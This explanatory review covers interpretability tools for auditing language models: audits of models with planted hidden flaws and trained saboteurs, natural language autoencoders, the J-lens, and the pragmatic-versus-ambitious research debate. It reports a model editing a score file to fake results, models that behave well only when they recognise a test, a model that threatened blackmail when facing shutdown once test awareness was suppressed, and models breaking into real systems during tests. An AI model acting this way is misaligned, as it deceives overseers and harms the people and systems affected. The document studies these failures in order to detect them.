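An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses about the flaw each time. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs. In these, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the flawed model. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the prompts made the model continue plain text, 53.2% when they made it write the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when they made it finish an answer that someone else had started.

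White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, did worse. They included sparse autoencoders, steering, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). Their average effect depended on how the model had learned the flaw and learned to hide it.

| Flaw planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
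|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Milder | Roughly none |
| Documents | Harsher | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Harsher | Down 3.8 points |

The white-box tools sometimes helped. In one set-up, the agent discovered a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two of the black-box tools. No white-box tool helped it find another flaw, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that flaw by having the model write users' messages, in many of which the imaginary user claimed to work at Anthropic.

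The poor results were partly due to the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In one model that cheated at programming, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better agent might do more with the same evidence.

The black-box tools' lead also came mostly from the models trained on documents, which are especially likely to reveal their flaws when asked to continue a text. On the models trained on conversations and then trained heavily not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The benchmark can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted flaw.

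Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include models without a planted flaw. They trained three of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, then tested all five with the company's usual behavioural audit. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of other conversations hid the incriminating ones.

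These saboteurs were not trained to conceal anything, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. An auditor hardly needs interpretability to catch a model like that. The tools should matter most when a model conceals its flaw, yet in AuditBench they did worst on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces its best guess at the activation, *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of

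‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The verbalizer has never received an activation in that position, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

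The researchers then trained the two models together. Reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that helped the reconstructor closely approximate the original activation, while the reconstructor learned to make better guesses from the same descriptions. This raised the figure to 60–80%. A separate penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting from readable English, but the training did not reward descriptions for being true. The researchers were relying on true descriptions being a good way to convey an activation's contents.

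They tested the method on the model with the planted reward-model goal. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the goal 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had planted it. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations and found one that mentioned "known reward model biases".

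This is an advance on searching the training data, but the test was easier than an audit of an unfamiliar model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the model's midpoint, because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not reward models. An auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The tool mainly helped the agents work out what the odd habits had in common, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

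The descriptions also contain invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way. The method also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to apply to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

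A good reconstruction does not prove that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument with an experiment on 40 conversations. A monitor model scored the true description of an activation higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false, the true description scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

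Better training can reduce invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the judge throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, limited the growth of invented claims by training on the whole range of activations that could fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

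Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make the tool less useful for audits. After the first 100 rounds, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem without writing out its reasoning. But they found evidence that the descriptions can reveal knowledge a model fails to report. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at judging an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either.

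### Planted flaws and natural ones

Because researchers know which flaws they planted, they can compare tools and discard those that fail. But planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a naturally arising flaw might be more diffuse. How researchers plant a flaw also affects the audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its planted bias into words and how often a black-box auditor discovered it.

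Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected surprising responses from ordinary language models and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of the function's inputs. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

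The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversations and asked it to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Giving it activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

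Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because they seem out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, that word may be active inside it even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. In the random-number example, by contrast, the cause was in the prompt, among many other things that had no effect.

Their result is evidence against using these tools to explain everyday behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about hidden goals. The researchers chose behaviours whose causes they could confirm by editing a prompt, and excluded steering and other interventions, which might have revealed more. A secret goal that a model developed during ordinary training would also be missing from the prompt, so it might stand out as a planted one does. But it might also be spread through the model in a way that no planted flaw is.

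## What interpretability has found in production models

Auditors examining a model with a planted flaw know there is something to find, but nobody knows whether a production model, one that a company offers to its customers, has a flaw or what kind it might be. Several of Anthropic's findings in production models concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its scores are a poor guide to how it will treat real users.

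### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did suspiciously well on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. Nanda (2025) said in a conference talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that it misbehaved 0% of the time but was also far better than earlier models at realising when it was being tested. The researchers wanted to know how it would behave if it didn't realise.

The researchers used a simple form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations. As Nanda describes it, they took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted it while the model took the tests. This seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could use them again.

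A later experiment on the same model used a different method and gave a similar result. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and was planning to shut the assistant down. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before it had written a word, its activations contained patterns linked to "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

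Neither experiment isolates evaluation awareness perfectly. Two prompts can differ in more than the intended way, and removing a model's pattern for "fake" might also make it worse at judging what is plausible. Anthropic concluded only that the good behaviour may have depended partly on the model knowing it was being tested, which seems right.

In this case, the suspicion came from the test results, and interpretability gave researchers a way to check it. Testers can always write a more realistic scenario, but a capable model may recognize that one as a test too.

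### Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release, natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into written descriptions, revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions often contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Changing the prompts is probably the better check, because two tools that use the same activations might make the same mistake.

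In another case from that audit, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. Anthropic found a pattern for "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit, and one for "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. The edit was visible in the model's actions, but the patterns suggest that the model knew it was faking the result and had not misunderstood the task.

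The labels "data manipulation" and "realistic" are fairly weak evidence on their own. Programmers also use "data manipulation" for honest work, and Anthropic said only that "realistic" likely reflected an intention to make the fake data look plausible. An investigator would want to check whether the same patterns also activate when a model edits a file legitimately.

### The J-lens and the J-space

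The researchers found these single-word patterns with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model could talk about, whether or not it is about to mention them (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

A slight change to a model's activation at one layer passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. For very small changes, the effect on the final layer is proportional to the change, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe the effect.

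On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with whatever it happens to be doing with the concept at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 prompts. If *h* is the activation at the chosen layer and *h′* is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one, the lens for that layer is

*J* = average of ∂*h′*/∂*h*

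To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens returned "spider" partway through the model's layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A readout like this could just reflect a computation that happens elsewhere, so the researchers also edited the activations. They swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in an activation and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

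Directions found this way make up what the researchers call the J-space. To see how much of a concept lies in it, they recorded the model's activation for each concept and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another, using changes of equal size. A trial succeeded if the new choice was among the model's five most likely outputs.

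| Direction changed | Share of the concept's variance | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens direction for the word | n/a | 88% |
| The concept's J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | About 93% | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the J-space. When the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering it at later layers, the remainder had no effect.

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, and only about 25 of its directions are meaningfully active at once. When the researchers deleted the J-space's active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

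This division is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a model's plans, because planning usually takes several steps. However, when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model had been trained so heavily on that skill that it didn't need the J-space. If training made a harmful habit equally automatic, the lens might miss it too.

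The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions in the text add very noisy measurements to the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and learns to discard the groups that give poor readouts. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

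Outsiders have checked parts of this work. Anthropic released its code, and *J-Space*, an independent article, reproduces a small example on an open model. The work was inspired by a theory that the brain makes a few pieces of information available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind that theory, describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic, which changed its paper partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

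The researchers also used the theory to train a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest" became active in the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement, which suggests that the change was more than cosmetic. But this kind of training could make the lens harder to trust. The lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so a model trained to talk about honesty may produce reassuring readouts whether or not it is honest.

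### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

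Investigators knew what the models had done but not why, and they mainly needed to find out whether the models had really believed that their targets were simulated. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

Researchers can probe a model's beliefs by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target is real. If it attacked just as often, that would count against the most innocent explanation, that it attacked only because it thought no real person was involved. But a model that suspects a test may not believe the statement, so replays alone can't easily separate a model that doesn't care whether the target is real from one that doesn't believe it is. Tools that read activations might help, if researchers can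 show that they distinguish the two in cases where the answer is known.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. A better scan might have shown how serious they were, but people would still have had to act on the findings. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

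### Evidence for release decisions

The interpretability findings from the Opus 4.6 audit were more like expert evidence than the formal scans Amodei had expected. Researchers examined particular transcripts, decided what the readouts meant and looked for other evidence. The findings could inform a judgement about the model but did not provide a pass-or-fail result.

Turning them into such a test would be difficult, because researchers can't count what a scan misses in a production model, and Gurnee and colleagues believe the J-lens captures what they are looking for only approximately and incompletely. A worrying readout could be a good reason to delay a release while someone investigates, but a clean readout is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

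### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved substantially towards research that it expected to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main focus had long been a research agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together.

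The team now works on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise, including describing their thinking at different levels of abstraction. A complete account of the circuits would be one such description, but the team no longer treats it as the main route to the others.

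Lindsey attributes the change to needs that have become more urgent. Developers can catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The team worries that this will work less well as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

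The incidents were another reason, because Anthropic needed to investigate what its models had done, find the causes and explain them clearly to the public. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, so that developers don't have to learn this from the next incident.

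These reasons hold even if full understanding is possible. Someone who expects a complete account of a network in ten years could still work on monitoring now, because companies are already deploying the models.

### DeepMind's "pragmatic" turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems directly on the path to safe AGI (artificial general intelligence). They would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests they can run on today's models in place of the problems they ultimately care about.

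In his talk, Nanda named the Sonnet 4.5 steering work as an important influence. He thought it mattered a great deal for safety, and pointed out that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it. He also cited his team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which had performed worse than simple probes but were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. The team had learned little while trying to improve the autoencoders' own scores, and much more once it asked what they were useful for.

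Nanda still wanted researchers to follow their curiosity, but for a limited time. His team aims to check after two weeks whether an idea has produced something testable on an objective task. He suggested that interpretability researchers could investigate suspicious acts, such as a model putting a security flaw into important monitoring code. To respond properly, a developer would need rigorous evidence of whether the model was malicious or confused. Explaining one act in this way is far easier than proving that a model will never deceive anyone, and it closely resembles what Anthropic had to do after the incidents of 2026.

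Nanda was more pessimistic about the older goal than Lindsey's reasons require. In a July 2025 interview, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give the robust guarantees some people wanted. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised the alternative as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

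### The case for the ambitious programme

Supporters of full understanding dispute that only practical tasks keep researchers honest. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of the goal, just as AI companies have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of AGI. One proposed test is to write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters for performance. Other tests ask whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Existing methods score far below perfect on such tests, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement.

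Some supporters also object to choosing research by its foreseeable uses. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. That is a fair point about Newton and Darwin, but plenty of other research with no foreseeable use never proved useful. The argument is a good reason for some researchers to continue with the ambitious programme, but it doesn't establish how many should.

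*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that pragmatists judge interpretability research against black-box methods on the same tasks, even though it has disadvantages that those methods avoid. Only work that beats the black-box baseline then survives, and that may not be the work that produces understanding. Lindsey's worry about monitoring strengthens this objection. If models increasingly reason without writing anything down, today's black-box methods will get worse, and a tool that performs worse than they do now may be the one that developers need later.

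The ambitious programme also continues inside Anthropic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) restates the hope of reading a network as people read a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. It studies a problem that would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. The features communicate through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so two unrelated features can have a strong connection that serves no purpose, which anyone reading the connections would mistake for a circuit.

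Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model and scored its connections by how much each affected the output and whether the effect was helpful. If researchers could reliably identify the useless connections, they could remove them and read the simpler network that remained. That network would describe the model's behaviour on every prompt, as the 2022 safety argument required, rather than on a single prompt, as a circuit graph does.

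It is hard to tell which connections are useless. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. Most of these are probably noise. But a model with a hidden trigger could have a connection that looks exactly the same until the trigger appears, and a researcher who removed it as noise would end up with a description that makes the model look safer than it is.
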